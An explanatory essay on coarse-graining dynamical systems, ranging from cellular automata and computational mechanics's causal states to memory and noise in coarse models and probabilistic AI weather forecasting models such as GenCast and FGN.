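*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the two-colour search to blocks of seven, which Song and Grochow estimated would have taken about 10²⁷ years by the old method. Their algorithm runs on a laptop because it abandons a partly specified map as soon as the map leads to a contradiction. They found 56 new pairs of fine and coarse rules, all with blocks of five or six, but none for the sixteen exceptions. They left open whether those sixteen rules have any coarse descriptions.

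### What the successful descriptions leave out

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on one lane. Each black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Counting the cars in each block of two cells gives three coarse states. Blocks with no cars are empty road, blocks with two are traffic jams, and blocks with one mostly show traffic moving freely, except near the edge of a jam. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that these counts follow an exact rule of their own, so the current counts are enough to predict the next ones, as with the Ehrenfests' molecules.

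Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. If its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128. This coarse description tracks the shrinking of wide black regions and leaves out the irregular pattern around them. Replacing one mixed block with another can change the fine pattern over an ever-growing region, but it never changes any coarse cell. The averages of a gas are similarly insensitive to errors in its microstate.

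Israeli and Goldenfeld call detail "relevant" if it affects the fine-grained future, even when it has no effect on the coarse one. They call detail irrelevant if its effects soon disappear from the fine pattern as well. Dropping only irrelevant detail preserves all the long-term behaviour but simplifies the description much less. In a six-cell version of rule 146, they could remove only 2 of the 64 block patterns this way.

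Rule 110 is the hardest test because it can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. With blocks of six, Israeli and Goldenfeld merged two of the 64 block patterns, leaving 63 coarse states. With blocks of twelve, they removed 1,131 of the 4,096 states, or 28%. All the detail they removed was irrelevant in their sense, so these coarse automata are as complex as rule 110.

They also found a coarse description of rule 110 that is easy to predict. With black as 1 and white as 0, rule 110 never produces a row containing 01010, so this pattern can appear only in the starting row. The coarse description maps the block 01010 to black and every other block of five cells to white. The whole coarse row is therefore white after one coarse step and stays white, which is rule 0. Although rule 110 can do any computation, this exact description of it predicts only that 01010 will not reappear.

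### Why coarser blocks should make success likelier

Using blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a working map for about a third of the elementary rules. They had at first expected few maps to pass, since the condition imposes far more constraints than a map has free choices. This holds for random automata. Among those with four colours, the same as the number of patterns in a block of two, they found a working two-colour map for about one in 16 million.

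Their explanation is that block rules are far from random. The table of what happens to every stretch of three blocks takes 128 bits for blocks of two and about 15 million bits for blocks of seven, but a short program can generate either table from the eight bits that specify the original rule. The length of the shortest program that produces an object is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, which Israeli and Goldenfeld divide by the object's length. This ratio falls towards zero for block rules as the blocks grow, and they conjecture that the resulting regularities make a working map almost certain to exist.

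They could not prove this, so they tested it numerically. They generated random automata whose tables came from short programs, usually 10,000 per setting, and found that the fraction with a working map approached one as the complexity fell. Magiera and Dzwinel used a different algorithm in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata* (2014) and also found that the share of elementary rules with a coarse description increases strongly with block size.

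Part of this success is trivial, however. As blocks get larger, it becomes almost certain that some pattern can never reappear, and one such pattern is enough to construct a map that gives rule 0 as the coarse rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore repeated the test with maps that give each colour to half of the states, and found much the same trend. This is better evidence, but if an automaton never produces half of its states, such a map can still lead to a coarse rule under which nothing happens. Their results make it plausible that most simple automata have some exact coarse description at a large enough scale, but not that most have an interesting one.

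### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its state after t steps much faster than by running all t steps. He conjectured that most automata with random-looking or complex behaviour are irreducible, and that irreducible processes are common in nature. He thinks this explains why scientists have had so little success predicting complex systems.

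Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that this conclusion assumes we want to predict every detail. Rule 110 is irreducible but has an exact coarse description that is predictable. An irreducible system can therefore be predictable in some respects. Wolfram had not quite denied this, since he accepted that irreducible systems can have pockets of reducibility.

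Rule 110 is weak evidence for any stronger claim. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote, it was the only elementary rule anyone had proved irreducible, so its reduction to rule 0 was their only proven example among the 256. In 2006 they added a more interesting example, a fourteen-colour automaton that can emulate any other. Its designers had left some entries in its table unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that a cell keeps its colour, and found a four-state coarse description in which nothing ever changes. This description correctly identifies three kinds of lasting structure, but omits all the activity that lets the automaton emulate others.

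The coarse description might also be irreducible. Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata* (2008), note that a coarse automaton with blocks of two needs only a quarter of the calculations, because it has half as many cells and takes half as many steps. This reduction is useful, but it is only a fixed factor, and learning the outcome may still require running every coarse step.

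Asking for less detail does not always make a question easier. Whether a row of cells will ever settle into a blank state needs only a yes-or-no answer, but Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that for automata like rule 110 this is a version of the halting problem, so no algorithm can answer it for every starting row. Knowing that 01010 never reappears would not help an agent that needed this answer.

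Sornette (2008), in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, draws a much broader conclusion from the same work. He argues that irreducibility doesn't hamper physics, because physicists ask only for approximate answers, and believes the same is true of every natural and social science with empirical foundations. The laws of thermodynamics and fluids support his claim about physics. The automata results prove that a system with irreducible detail can still follow a predictable coarse law, but they cannot show that economies or earthquakes have such laws for the quantities people want to forecast.

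### Exact but useless descriptions

A collapsed description, which puts every fine-grained state in the same bin, trivially satisfies the commuting condition. The system can never leave that bin, so the closure error is zero.

Song and Grochow exclude maps of this kind "by fiat", as do Israeli and Goldenfeld. But excluding them is not enough. The coarse description of rule 110 by rule 0 has two coarse states, but only one appears after the first step. At the other extreme, giving each fine-grained state its own bin also passes the test but saves no effort. A description that passes must therefore still meet the second requirement, that the coarse state be informative.

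Weeks and colleagues measure how informative a coarse description is by the mutual information between the coarse and fine patterns. In an exact description, the fine state determines the coarse state, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the coarse pattern. An exact description whose coarse pattern hardly varies therefore scores low.

They compared two coarse descriptions of rule 162, both with blocks of two, over 50 runs from random rows of 1,000 cells. The first maps only black-black to black and follows rule 128 exactly. It provided 0.28 bits about the fine pattern for each group of three coarse cells after four coarse steps, and 0.09 after ten, because most of the coarse rows had turned entirely white by then. The second maps only white-white to white and uses rule 170, which shifts the whole coarse pattern one cell to the left each step. This description is sometimes wrong,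 so it fails the test, and about half a bit of its pattern had no counterpart in the fine one. But it provided 1.88 bits after four steps and 1.83 after ten, because it follows diagonal streaks that persist in rule 162. It is therefore the better choice for predicting where those streaks will be.

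## Finding the variables that are missing

A description that fails the test may only be missing a variable. In the car example, it was easy to add velocity to position because velocity is a familiar quantity. In an unfamiliar system, the missing variable has to be found from the observations. Shalizi and Moore describe a procedure for doing this, which uses the fact that when a description is incomplete, information about the past improves a forecast that already uses the present.

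1. Start with the quantities an observer can measure and wants to predict.
2. Check whether earlier measurements improve a forecast based on the present ones.
3. If they do, add a variable that supplies the missing information, and return to step 2.

Suppose the observations are single photographs of a frictionless pendulum, which swings 10° to either side and appears in eight photographs per swing. In one of them it hangs straight down. The next will show it 7° to the left or 7° to the right, and nobody can tell which, because a photograph doesn't record the direction of motion. The previous photograph settles the question. For small swings, the angle θ follows the rule

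θₜ₊₁ = 2 cos(2π/n) θₜ − θₜ₋₁

where n is the number of photographs per swing. Two successive angles determine the next one exactly, so a third adds nothing and the procedure stops. The repaired state can be the last two angles, or the present angle and the angular velocity. These are equivalent, since either pair can be calculated from the other.

Several variables can usually complete a description, and Shalizi and Moore treat the choice among them as a matter of convenience. For an ideal gas of known pressure and volume, measuring the temperature or counting the molecules gives the same macrostates. The response of a piece of iron to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was exposed to earlier, but a physicist can measure its present magnetization instead of recording that history. If no instrument can measure a suitable variable, the observer can construct one from past observations.

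The same check can show that a description includes too much detail. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals behave identically when turned end to end, so an instrument that distinguished their two ends would record a meaningless difference. The time between measurements also matters. If someone measured the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, one year's readings would not help predict the next year's.

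Spin glasses, magnets in which the forces between atoms conflict, are a harder case. Their response to a magnetic field varies with the field's frequency over sixteen orders of magnitude. Shalizi and Moore propose describing a spin glass by the probability that it occupies each of its many local energy minima. This description doesn't need the magnet's history, but the number of variables is itself macroscopic, so it may be too large to use.

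### Causal states

*Computational mechanics*, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989, constructs the end result of this procedure directly. It sorts histories of observations into groups called *causal states*. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

h ~ h′ if and only if P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

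A forecaster who knows only the causal state can predict as well as one who remembers the whole history. No coarser grouping allows this, because it would have to merge histories with different forecasts. If rain follows one history 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the two are equally common, a forecaster who cannot tell them apart has to forecast 50% for both. Any grouping that loses no predictive power must therefore be the causal states or a finer division of them.

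The causal states also form a Markov process, even when the observations don't, because the present causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state. Their entropy is called the *statistical complexity*:

C_μ = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of causal state s. C_μ measures how much information about the past an optimal forecaster must keep.

For example, suppose a machine tosses a fair coin repeatedly and prints 0 for heads and 11 for tails. An observer sees only the printed digits, such as 0110111100. The table gives the forecasts after a 0 and some number of 1s.

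| Digits since the last 0, inclusive | Chance that 0 is next | Chance that 1 is next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0111 | 0 | 1 |

The last digit is not enough, because a 1 may be the first or the second of its pair. Remembering any fixed number of digits doesn't fix this, since a run of 1s can always be longer. But there are only two causal states. The number of 1s since the last 0 is either even, which means a toss comes next, or odd, which means a 1 is certain. One extra binary variable that records whether this number is even or odd is therefore enough.

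The machine tosses once every 1.5 digits on average, so it is about to toss before two-thirds of the digits and halfway through a pair before the other third. The statistical complexity is −⅔ log₂ ⅔ − ⅓ log₂ ⅓, or about 0.92 bits. A forecaster who knows the causal state still cannot predict the tosses, so the completed description is stochastic.

### Where the observer's choice enters

Shalizi and Moore argue that the macrostates of physics are causal states, meaning the coarsest refinement of a chosen set of observables that predicts its own future. On their account, the observer first chooses what to measure and predict, based on the available instruments and on what the observer finds interesting. The dynamics then determine which distinctions are necessary. Someone who wants to predict the density at each point of a fluid will need different macrostates from someone who wants only its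 total energy, and both can be right.

Shalizi and Moore also compare how much of the information in each description helps with prediction. For a cubic centimetre of argon, they calculate that the internal energy has an entropy of 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87%) help to predict its future in steps of a millisecond. The microstate contains 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help, even with steps of a nanosecond. The figures depend on how finely one measures the energy, but the comparison explains why physicists prefer the coarse variable. It doesn't explain why a few variables, such as temperature, work for almost every material, and they say that, to their knowledge, nobody has explained this.

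### Three kinds of closure

Checking the past can miss a variable. Suppose another machine tosses a fair coin at every step but displays each result one step late. The displayed results are still a series of fair coin tosses, so earlier ones don't help predict the next, and the procedure stops at once with a single causal state. But the latest toss, which hasn't been displayed yet, determines the next display. Detecting this kind of omission requires comparing the coarse description with the fine-grained system.

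*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a coarse process can be self-contained. The motivating example is software, which follows its own rules whatever the electrons in the transistors are doing. As before, x is the fine-grained state and z is the coarse state.

- **Informational closure.** The fine-grained past adds nothing to a forecast based on the coarse past: I(past of x; future of z | past of z) = 0.
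- **Causal closure.** One can sort either coarse histories or fine-grained histories by their forecasts of the coarse future. The process is causally closed if both methods produce the same groups.
- **Computational closure.** The causal states of the fine-grained process, which predict its whole future, determine the causal states of the coarse process.

Rosas and colleagues prove that the first two are equivalent. If the fine-grained past adds nothing to the prediction, the groups made from coarse histories already lose no predictive power, so both methods give the unique coarsest grouping with this property. Causal closure is therefore a statement about prediction, despite its name. Rosas and colleagues add that it guarantees the effects of interventions only if the fine-grained description leaves nothing out.

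Either of these properties implies computational closure if the coarse state depends only on the present fine-grained state, because the causal states that predict the whole fine-grained future also predict the coarse part of it. The converse is false. In the delayed coin, which is equivalent to one of their counterexamples, the display has only one causal state. Any fine-grained causal state trivially determines it, so the display is computationally closed even though it omits the most useful variable. Computational closure alone is therefore weak evidence that a coarse description is complete.

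Unlike the earlier test, informational closure allows the forecaster to use the whole coarse past. If an observer photographs a pendulum four times per full swing and records only which side it is on, the record reads right, right, left, left, and so on. The observer can't predict the next entry from the last one alone but can from the last two, and knowing the exact angle and velocity would not improve the prediction.

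| System | Coarse state | Present coarse state is enough | Informational and causal closure | Computational closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Ehrenfests' molecules | Number on the left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pendulum, four photographs per swing | Side | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delayed coin | Displayed result | No | No | Yes |

One of their larger examples is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Each neuron i has a state xᵢ of +1 (on) or −1 (off), and the network stores several patterns of this kind. The coarse state lists how closely the present activity matches each pattern. For pattern μ, whose entry for neuron i is pᵢ^μ, the match is

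z^μ = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ^μ xᵢ

where n is the number of neurons. This equals 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. The standard rule for setting the connections makes the input to neuron j equal to Σ pⱼ^μ z^μ, summed over the patterns. The input determines the probability that the neuron will be on at the next step, so the matches contain everything in the present activity that affects the next. In a network with 1,000 neurons and five patterns, five numbers can replace a list of 1,000.

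Their finding that a magnet's energy is causally closed relies on assuming that the energy stays the same when any of the magnet's spins, the tiny magnets inside it, trade places. This assumption fails for the standard model in which each spin interacts only with its neighbours on a grid. In a grid of upward spins, turning over two isolated spins adds the same energy as turning over three in a row. Turning one spin back removes half of that added energy in the first case and at most a quarter in the second, so the current energy alone doesn't determine the probabilities of the next energy.

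### The smallest world an agent cannot tell from the real one

An agent's actions also affect what it observes next. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) extend causal states to include actions. They consider testing an AI agent in a simulated world before deploying it, and ask how small the simulation can be without the agent noticing. The title refers to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which cannot tell that all its sensations come from a computer.

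They define the agent's *interface* as the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. If a simulation reproduces these probabilities exactly, no agent limited to that interface can distinguish it from the real world, however intelligent the agent is. Two histories of actions and outcomes count as equivalent if they give the same outcome probabilities for every sequence of future actions. The groups of equivalent histories are the states of a model called the ε-transducer.

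*Bisimulation* shrinks an existing simulation by merging two states if, for every action, they give the same probabilities for the next outcome and the next merged state. This is Kemeny and Snell's condition with actions and outcomes added. A predictive model is one whose state contains only information available from past actions and outcomes. Rosas and colleagues prove that shrinking any predictive model by bisimulation leads to the ε-transducer. The ε-transducer is therefore the smallest predictive model, and it contains everything an agent could learn through its interface that would help it predict.

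Their example is a robot that can move the top card of a deck to the back or shuffle the deck, but sees only whether the top card is red or black. They count 13! (about 6.2 billion) arrangements, which is the number for a 13-card deck. They claim that the robot needs to remember only how many cards of each colour it has seen since the last shuffle, which takes about 13² (169) states. This is too few, because cards moved to the back return in the same order, so the robot could predict their colours by remembering that order. Doing so takes at most 16,383 states, one for each sequence of up to 13 colours, which is still far fewer than 6.2 billion.

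The interface plays the same role here as the choice of observables in Shalizi and Moore's work. If the robot could also read the numbers on the cards, the small simulation would no longer deceive it.

A simulation can be even smaller than the ε-transducer if it uses facts that the agent cannot infer. Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest ordinary simulation. If they allow negative "probabilities", standard linear algebra can find a smallest model, but nobody can run that model by drawing one state after another, and its states are hard to interpret.

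### Infinitely many causal states

A process that is easy to simulate may have infinitely many causal states. In an example from *Software in the natural world*, a Markov chain has three states, a, b and c, but an observer sees only whether it is in a. Many transition probabilities give this result, including these:

| From | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| c | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

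The longer the chain stays away from a, the more likely it is to be in c. The chance that a comes next is 50% immediately after a, then 30%, 17%, 12% and 11% after one, two, three and four steps away. It keeps falling towards 10% without ever reaching it, so each extra step away produces a new causal state. An approximate forecaster needs far fewer states, because treating all absences of four or more steps as the same changes the forecast by less than one percentage point.

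This chain also complicates Shalizi and Moore's identification of macrostates with causal states. The chain can be in c after an absence of any length, so one fine-grained state can occur in many different causal states. The identification works best when the present fine-grained state determines what an observer would have seen earlier, as it does under Newton's laws.

Even a finite set of causal states can take a lot of data to find. There are about a million possible histories of 20 binary digits. Estimating one probability for each history to within about a percentage point takes some 2,500 cases of that history, so if all the histories were equally common, the observer would need about 2.6 billion digits. Shalizi and Moore cite algorithms that converge on the correct causal states given enough data, and conclude that observers can infer them reliably. Rosas and colleagues are more cautious,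 and say the main obstacle to applying their theory is estimating large sets of causal states. Their caution seems justified, since a guarantee of eventual convergence doesn't limit how much data is needed. An observer also can't prove from finite data that two histories give exactly the same forecast.

### State variables from video

An ideal pendulum has infinitely many causal states, one for every combination of angle and velocity, but two continuous variables are enough to describe them. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to work out from video alone how many such variables a system has, and to find a usable set of them. They collected videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames.

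Their method has two stages. First, a neural network receives two successive frames, each containing 49,152 numbers, compresses them into a latent state and uses it to predict the next two frames. The researchers then estimate how many independent directions the latent states vary in by measuring how quickly the number of neighbours around each one grows with distance. If the latent states lie along a curve, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, while on a surface it quadruples the number. In the second stage, another network compresses the latent states into that many variables.

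Chen and colleagues report accurate counts for every system whose true number of variables is known. A single pendulum has two, for example, and a rigid double pendulum has four. They could not check their counts for the lava lamp or the flames, whose true numbers are unknown. They needed the two stages because predictions failed when they forced the first network to use so few variables directly. The compact variables also gave stable long rollouts, whereas networks with larger latent states often produced blurred images or a plain background after a few steps.

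The researchers gave the network frames in pairs, so it did not have to discover that one frame is insufficient. It also had to predict the whole image, so it had to account for every visible flicker of a flame. Even when the number of variables is correct, the set can be wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that kinetic and potential energy could replace a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, but the two energies don't determine whether the pendulum is rising or falling. An earlier measurement would still improve the forecast, so this pair is incomplete by Shalizi and Moore's test.

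Later researchers have looked for predictive states inside networks that weren't designed to find them. Adam Shai and others, cited by Rosas and colleagues, found a representation of *belief states* inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an observer should assign to a process's hidden states. A network can represent infinitely many belief states with a few continuous numbers. For the three-state chain, it needs only one number, the growing probability that the chain is in c.

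## Why the coarse model is stochastic, and when it needs memory

Even if the world is deterministic, an observer who has extracted every useful variable from the past may still have to forecast in probabilities. For example, one deterministic rule takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step, and drops the whole-number part of the result. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left, so 0.0110… becomes 0.110… and then 0.10….

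A coarse state that keeps only the first digit records whether x is in the lower or upper half of the range. At each step the second digit becomes the first, but the coarse state doesn't include the second digit. If the starting number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its digits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The coarse state then behaves exactly like a series of fair coin tosses, so its past values don't help predict the next one.

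The odds in a coarse rule come from the fine-grained states that share a bin:

P(z′ | z) = Σ P(x | z), summed over the states x in bin z that move to bin z′

Here the sum becomes a length. Half of the numbers that begin with 0 have a second digit of 0, so the chance of another 0 is 50%. This figure depends on both the doubling rule and how the discarded digits are distributed. If x starts at one-third, which is 0.010101… in binary, the first digit alternates forever and the 50% forecast is poor. Borel proved in 1909 that in almost every number, all digit sequences of the same length are equally common in the long run, so starting points like one-third are negligibly rare.

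A coarse model needs memory when the past gives information about which states in the bin are more likely, because this changes P(x | z). The past gives no such information under the doubling rule, because the rule discards each digit after it appears in the coarse state.

### A pollen grain in water

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water. The jiggling comes from water molecules, which strike a grain one micrometre wide roughly 10¹⁹ times a second. In 1908 the physicist Paul Langevin described the motion without following any of the molecules. Along one direction, his equation is

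m dv/dt = −γv + ξ(t)

where m is the grain's mass and v its velocity. The left side is mass times acceleration, so the right side lists the forces. The drag, −γv, always opposes the motion, because a moving grain hits more molecules in front than behind. The constant γ depends on the size of the grain and the viscosity of the water. The random force, ξ(t), is what remains of the collisions once their average effect is in the drag. It averages zero, and its values at different times are independent.

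The strength of the random force follows from the drag. Let S measure how much randomness ξ adds per unit of time. In a short interval Δt, drag reduces the average of v² by 2γ⟨v²⟩Δt/m, and the random force raises it by SΔt/m². These balance when

⟨v²⟩ = S/(2γm)

A grain at the temperature of the water must have ⟨v²⟩ = k_BT/m, so S = 2γk_BT. Stronger drag therefore requires stronger noise, which makes sense because the same collisions cause both. A model with the correct drag but no noise would predict that the grain stops, and one with too little noise would predict a grain colder than the water.

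For a grain one micrometre wide at room temperature, drag removes most of any initial velocity in about 56 nanoseconds (m/γ). After that the grain moves randomly, and the spread of its possible positions grows with the square root of time, reaching 0.9 micrometres after one second and 9 micrometres after a hundred seconds. If the grain is filmed at thirty frames a second, adding velocity to the coarse state doesn't help, although velocity was essential for the car.

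Langevin's equation also assumes that drag depends only on the grain's present velocity. But a moving grain sets the water around it in motion, and this flow takes about 250 nanoseconds to spread one grain radius. The flow outlasts the grain's own velocity, so the force on the grain depends on how it was moving earlier. A model of the grain's velocity over tens of nanoseconds therefore needs memory, although a model of its position over seconds doesn't.

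### A rule, a memory and a noise

In the 1960s the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hajime Mori showed how to split the motion of any set of kept variables into three parts. In the simplest form, for one kept variable z, their equation is

dz/dt = Ωz(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(s) z(t − s) ds + F(t)

The first term depends only on the present value of z, with a constant Ω. The integral is a memory of past values, where K(s) weights the value from s seconds ago. F(t) is noise that depends on the starting values of the discarded variables.

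Two equations are enough to show where these terms come from. Suppose a kept variable z and a discarded variable y affect each other:

dz/dt = −az + by

dy/dt = cz − ky

The second equation can be solved for y:

y(t) = e^(−kt) y(0) + c ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ks) z(t − s) ds

Substituting this into the first equation removes y:

dz/dt = −az(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ks) z(t − s) ds + b e^(−kt) y(0)

The memory arises because z influenced y in the past and y influences z now. The last term is the noise. It is deterministic, but an observer who doesn't know y(0) can't predict it. The noise from a single discarded variable soon dies away, but the combined effect of billions of variables oscillating at different rates continues indefinitely and looks like Langevin's random force.

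The Mori–Zwanzig equation is exact, and it shows what an approximation leaves out. But finding K and F exactly requires solving for the motion of the discarded variables, which a coarse description is meant to avoid. The equation also holds for any choice of kept variables, so it doesn't help us choose which ones to keep.

### When memory fades

In the example, the weight of a past value falls as e^(−ks). If k is 100 per second, a value from a twentieth of a second ago has less than 1% of the weight of the present one. If z takes a second or more to change noticeably, it is almost constant over the period that matters, so z(t) can replace z(t − s) and the integral becomes

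bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ks) z(t − s) ds ≈ (bc/k) z(t)

The memory then becomes a correction to the rule that uses only present values. Langevin's drag arises this way because the velocities of water molecules stop being correlated with their earlier values within about a trillionth of a second, tens of thousands of times faster than the grain's velocity does. If k is instead 1 per second, a value from one second ago still has 37% of the full weight, so a model without memory would make systematic errors.

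A coarse model can therefore do without memory when the discarded variables are much faster than the kept ones, which physicists call *separation of timescales*. When one discarded variable is slow, the easiest fix is to keep it. Adding y to the coarse state removes the memory completely. But some memories fade too gradually for any short list of extra variables to reproduce exactly. The effect of the water flow around the grain, for example, decays as a power of time instead of exponentially.

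Turbulence has no gap between slow and fast timescales. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, and according to Andrey Kolmogorov's 1941 theory, an eddy's lifetime is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so halving the size shortens the lifetime by only 37%. Whatever cutoff size a modeller chooses, the largest discarded eddies last nearly as long as the smallest kept ones.

The same difficulty appears at critical points, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. At that temperature, patches of aligned spins exist at every size from a few atoms to the whole sample. In a standard two-dimensional model, a patch twice as wide lasts about 4.5 times as long, so the lifetimes again form a continuous range.

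### Why a single best guess fails

Engineers often train a predictor to minimize the squared error of a single guess. Suppose a ball rolls one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal probability. If left is −1 and right is +1, the expected squared error of a guess g is

½(g + 1)² + ½(g − 1)² = g² + 1

This error is smallest at g = 0, the middle, where the ball never goes. Always guessing "right" is correct half the time, but its expected error is 2, twice that of guessing g = 0. In general, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Averaging images produces a blur, as researchers have found with video prediction.

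Quantities calculated from the average can also be wrong. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or the west, its average velocity is zero. A turbine operator who relied on that average would expect no power, even though the wind speed will be 10 metres per second in either case.

A probabilistic forecast needs a score that compares a whole distribution with one outcome. Weather forecasters use the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

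CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term penalizes distance from the outcome, and the second stops a forecaster from scoring well by hiding uncertainty. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives the ball equal chances of left and right scores 1 − ½ = 0.5 whichever way the ball goes. Guessing the middle scores 1, and always guessing "right" averages 1. The expected CRPS is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities.

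### Clouds smaller than the grid

Weather forecasting is the best-tested case of a stochastic coarse model, because forecasters can check their predictions against the actual weather every day. A global weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and keeps one value of each variable per cell. GenCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, keeps 84 values, including temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, for each of about a million places up to 28 kilometres apart. Those 87 million numbers are still a coarse description, because many clouds are only a kilometre wide and some of the eddies that carry heat up from the ground are only a few metres wide.

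Traditional models solve the equations of fluid flow on such a grid and use extra formulas to estimate the average effect of clouds and eddies from the values in each cell. The average effect isn't enough, because it is less steady than the averages of a gas. A cell may contain only 25 storm clouds, and a count that small fluctuates by about 20%, as the count of 25 molecules did. Storms can also last for hours, so they don't change much faster than the weather the grid describes.

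Forecasters therefore add noise. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physics model many times to produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts called members. According to *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), the members start from slightly different estimates of the current weather, and random terms perturb the model as it runs. The different starts represent errors in measuring the weather, and the random terms represent errors in the model, including what the grid leaves out. If 15 of 50 members predict a storm, the forecast probability is 30%.

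### Learning the noise as well as the rule

Google DeepMind trained an earlier network, GraphCast, to minimize squared error on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. GraphCast returns a single forecast. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) compared GraphCast with GenCast on Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. Individual GenCast forecasts were as sharp as the real weather data both one day and fifteen days ahead. GraphCast's forecasts were blurred, especially at fifteen days, and resembled the average of 50 GenCast forecasts. GraphCast's predicted wind speeds were also much too low, as expected from the turbine example, while GenCast's had little bias.

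GenCast is a *diffusion model*, the type of network behind many image generators. For each 12-hour step, it fills the grid with random numbers and repeatedly refines them into a weather state that fits the two preceding states. Different random numbers give different forecasts, so repeated runs produce an ensemble. GenCast therefore has all three Mori–Zwanzig parts: a learned rule, noise at every step, and a short memory, which is the one state it uses from before the current one.

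Price and colleagues also made an ensemble from GraphCast by varying only its starting conditions. It did much worse than GenCast, and its forecasts were too similar to one another. This suggests that adding noise only at the start can't replace adding it at every step. But GraphCast's training also makes it smooth out small-scale weather, which may explain some of the difference.

Two newer models are trained directly on the CRPS. Lang and colleagues train ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS by generating a small ensemble of forecasts and adjusting the model's weights to lower the ensemble's score. The standard correction for small ensembles gives a pair of forecasts a perfect score if one of them is exactly right, however wrong the other is, so they mixed in 5% of the uncorrected score. AIFS-CRPS kept small-scale detail over ten days, while an earlier version trained on squared error lost it.

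The other model is FGN, GenCast's successor, which Google runs as WeatherNext 2. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of uncertainty in it. Random numbers represent weather that the grid doesn't resolve, and four separately trained networks represent uncertainty about which rule is right.

The table compares the models. A target is one variable at one height and one lead time, the interval between making a forecast and the moment it predicts.

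| Model | What training minimizes | Noise in each step | Result by CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, varied starts | Squared error | None | Beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 27% of targets |
| GenCast | Error in removing noise from weather states | A whole grid of random numbers | Beat the physics ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets |
| AIFS-CRPS | Modified CRPS | Random numbers across an internal grid | Beat the physics ensemble on most variables and lead times |
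| FGN | CRPS | 32 random numbers | Beat GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average |

FGN uses only 32 random numbers to generate a forecast of 87 million values. Its training scores each place separately, so a model could in principle score well while treating the weather in neighbouring towns as unrelated. But the same 32 numbers affect the calculation everywhere on the globe, and Alet and colleagues think this makes it easiest for the network to learn how places vary together. FGN also beat GenCast by 8.7% on regional averages, and its forecasts of cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead. However, some of its humidity maps contain faint honeycomb patterns, which may mean that 32 numbers are slightly too few. The researchers also had to replace one of the trained networks because it produced unstable rollouts.

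The physics ensemble was at a disadvantage in some of these comparisons. Price and colleagues used its forecasts from 2019, when its grid spacing was 0.2°, and ECMWF has since halved the spacing to 0.1°. However, the physics ensemble started with slightly more recent observations than GenCast did. All the learned models in the table depend on physics models to estimate the current weather before they forecast.

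A finer grid can still matter for local forecasts. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) compares AIFS-CRPS with MOGREPS-UK, a physics ensemble from Britain's Met Office with a grid spacing of about two kilometres. MOGREPS-UK predicted temperatures at UK locations better than AIFS-CRPS at every lead time except five days. A blend of the two beat both at every lead time, so each contains some information that the other lacks.

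### Forecasting records

Record heat, cold and wind are a harder test, because averaging removes the peaks. Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast and two other deterministic networks predicted too few records, and that the records they did predict were too mild. The shortfall grew with the size of the record. They concluded that AI weather models have a structural difficulty predicting conditions beyond their training data.

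But *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the average would show this pattern. Suppose the best possible forecast for each of many afternoons is 35 °C, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 2 °C. On afternoons that turn out hotter than 39 °C, the forecast is too low by 4.7 °C on average, and on those hotter than 41 °C, by 6.6 °C. The error grows because a higher threshold selects days on which the unpredictable part was larger.

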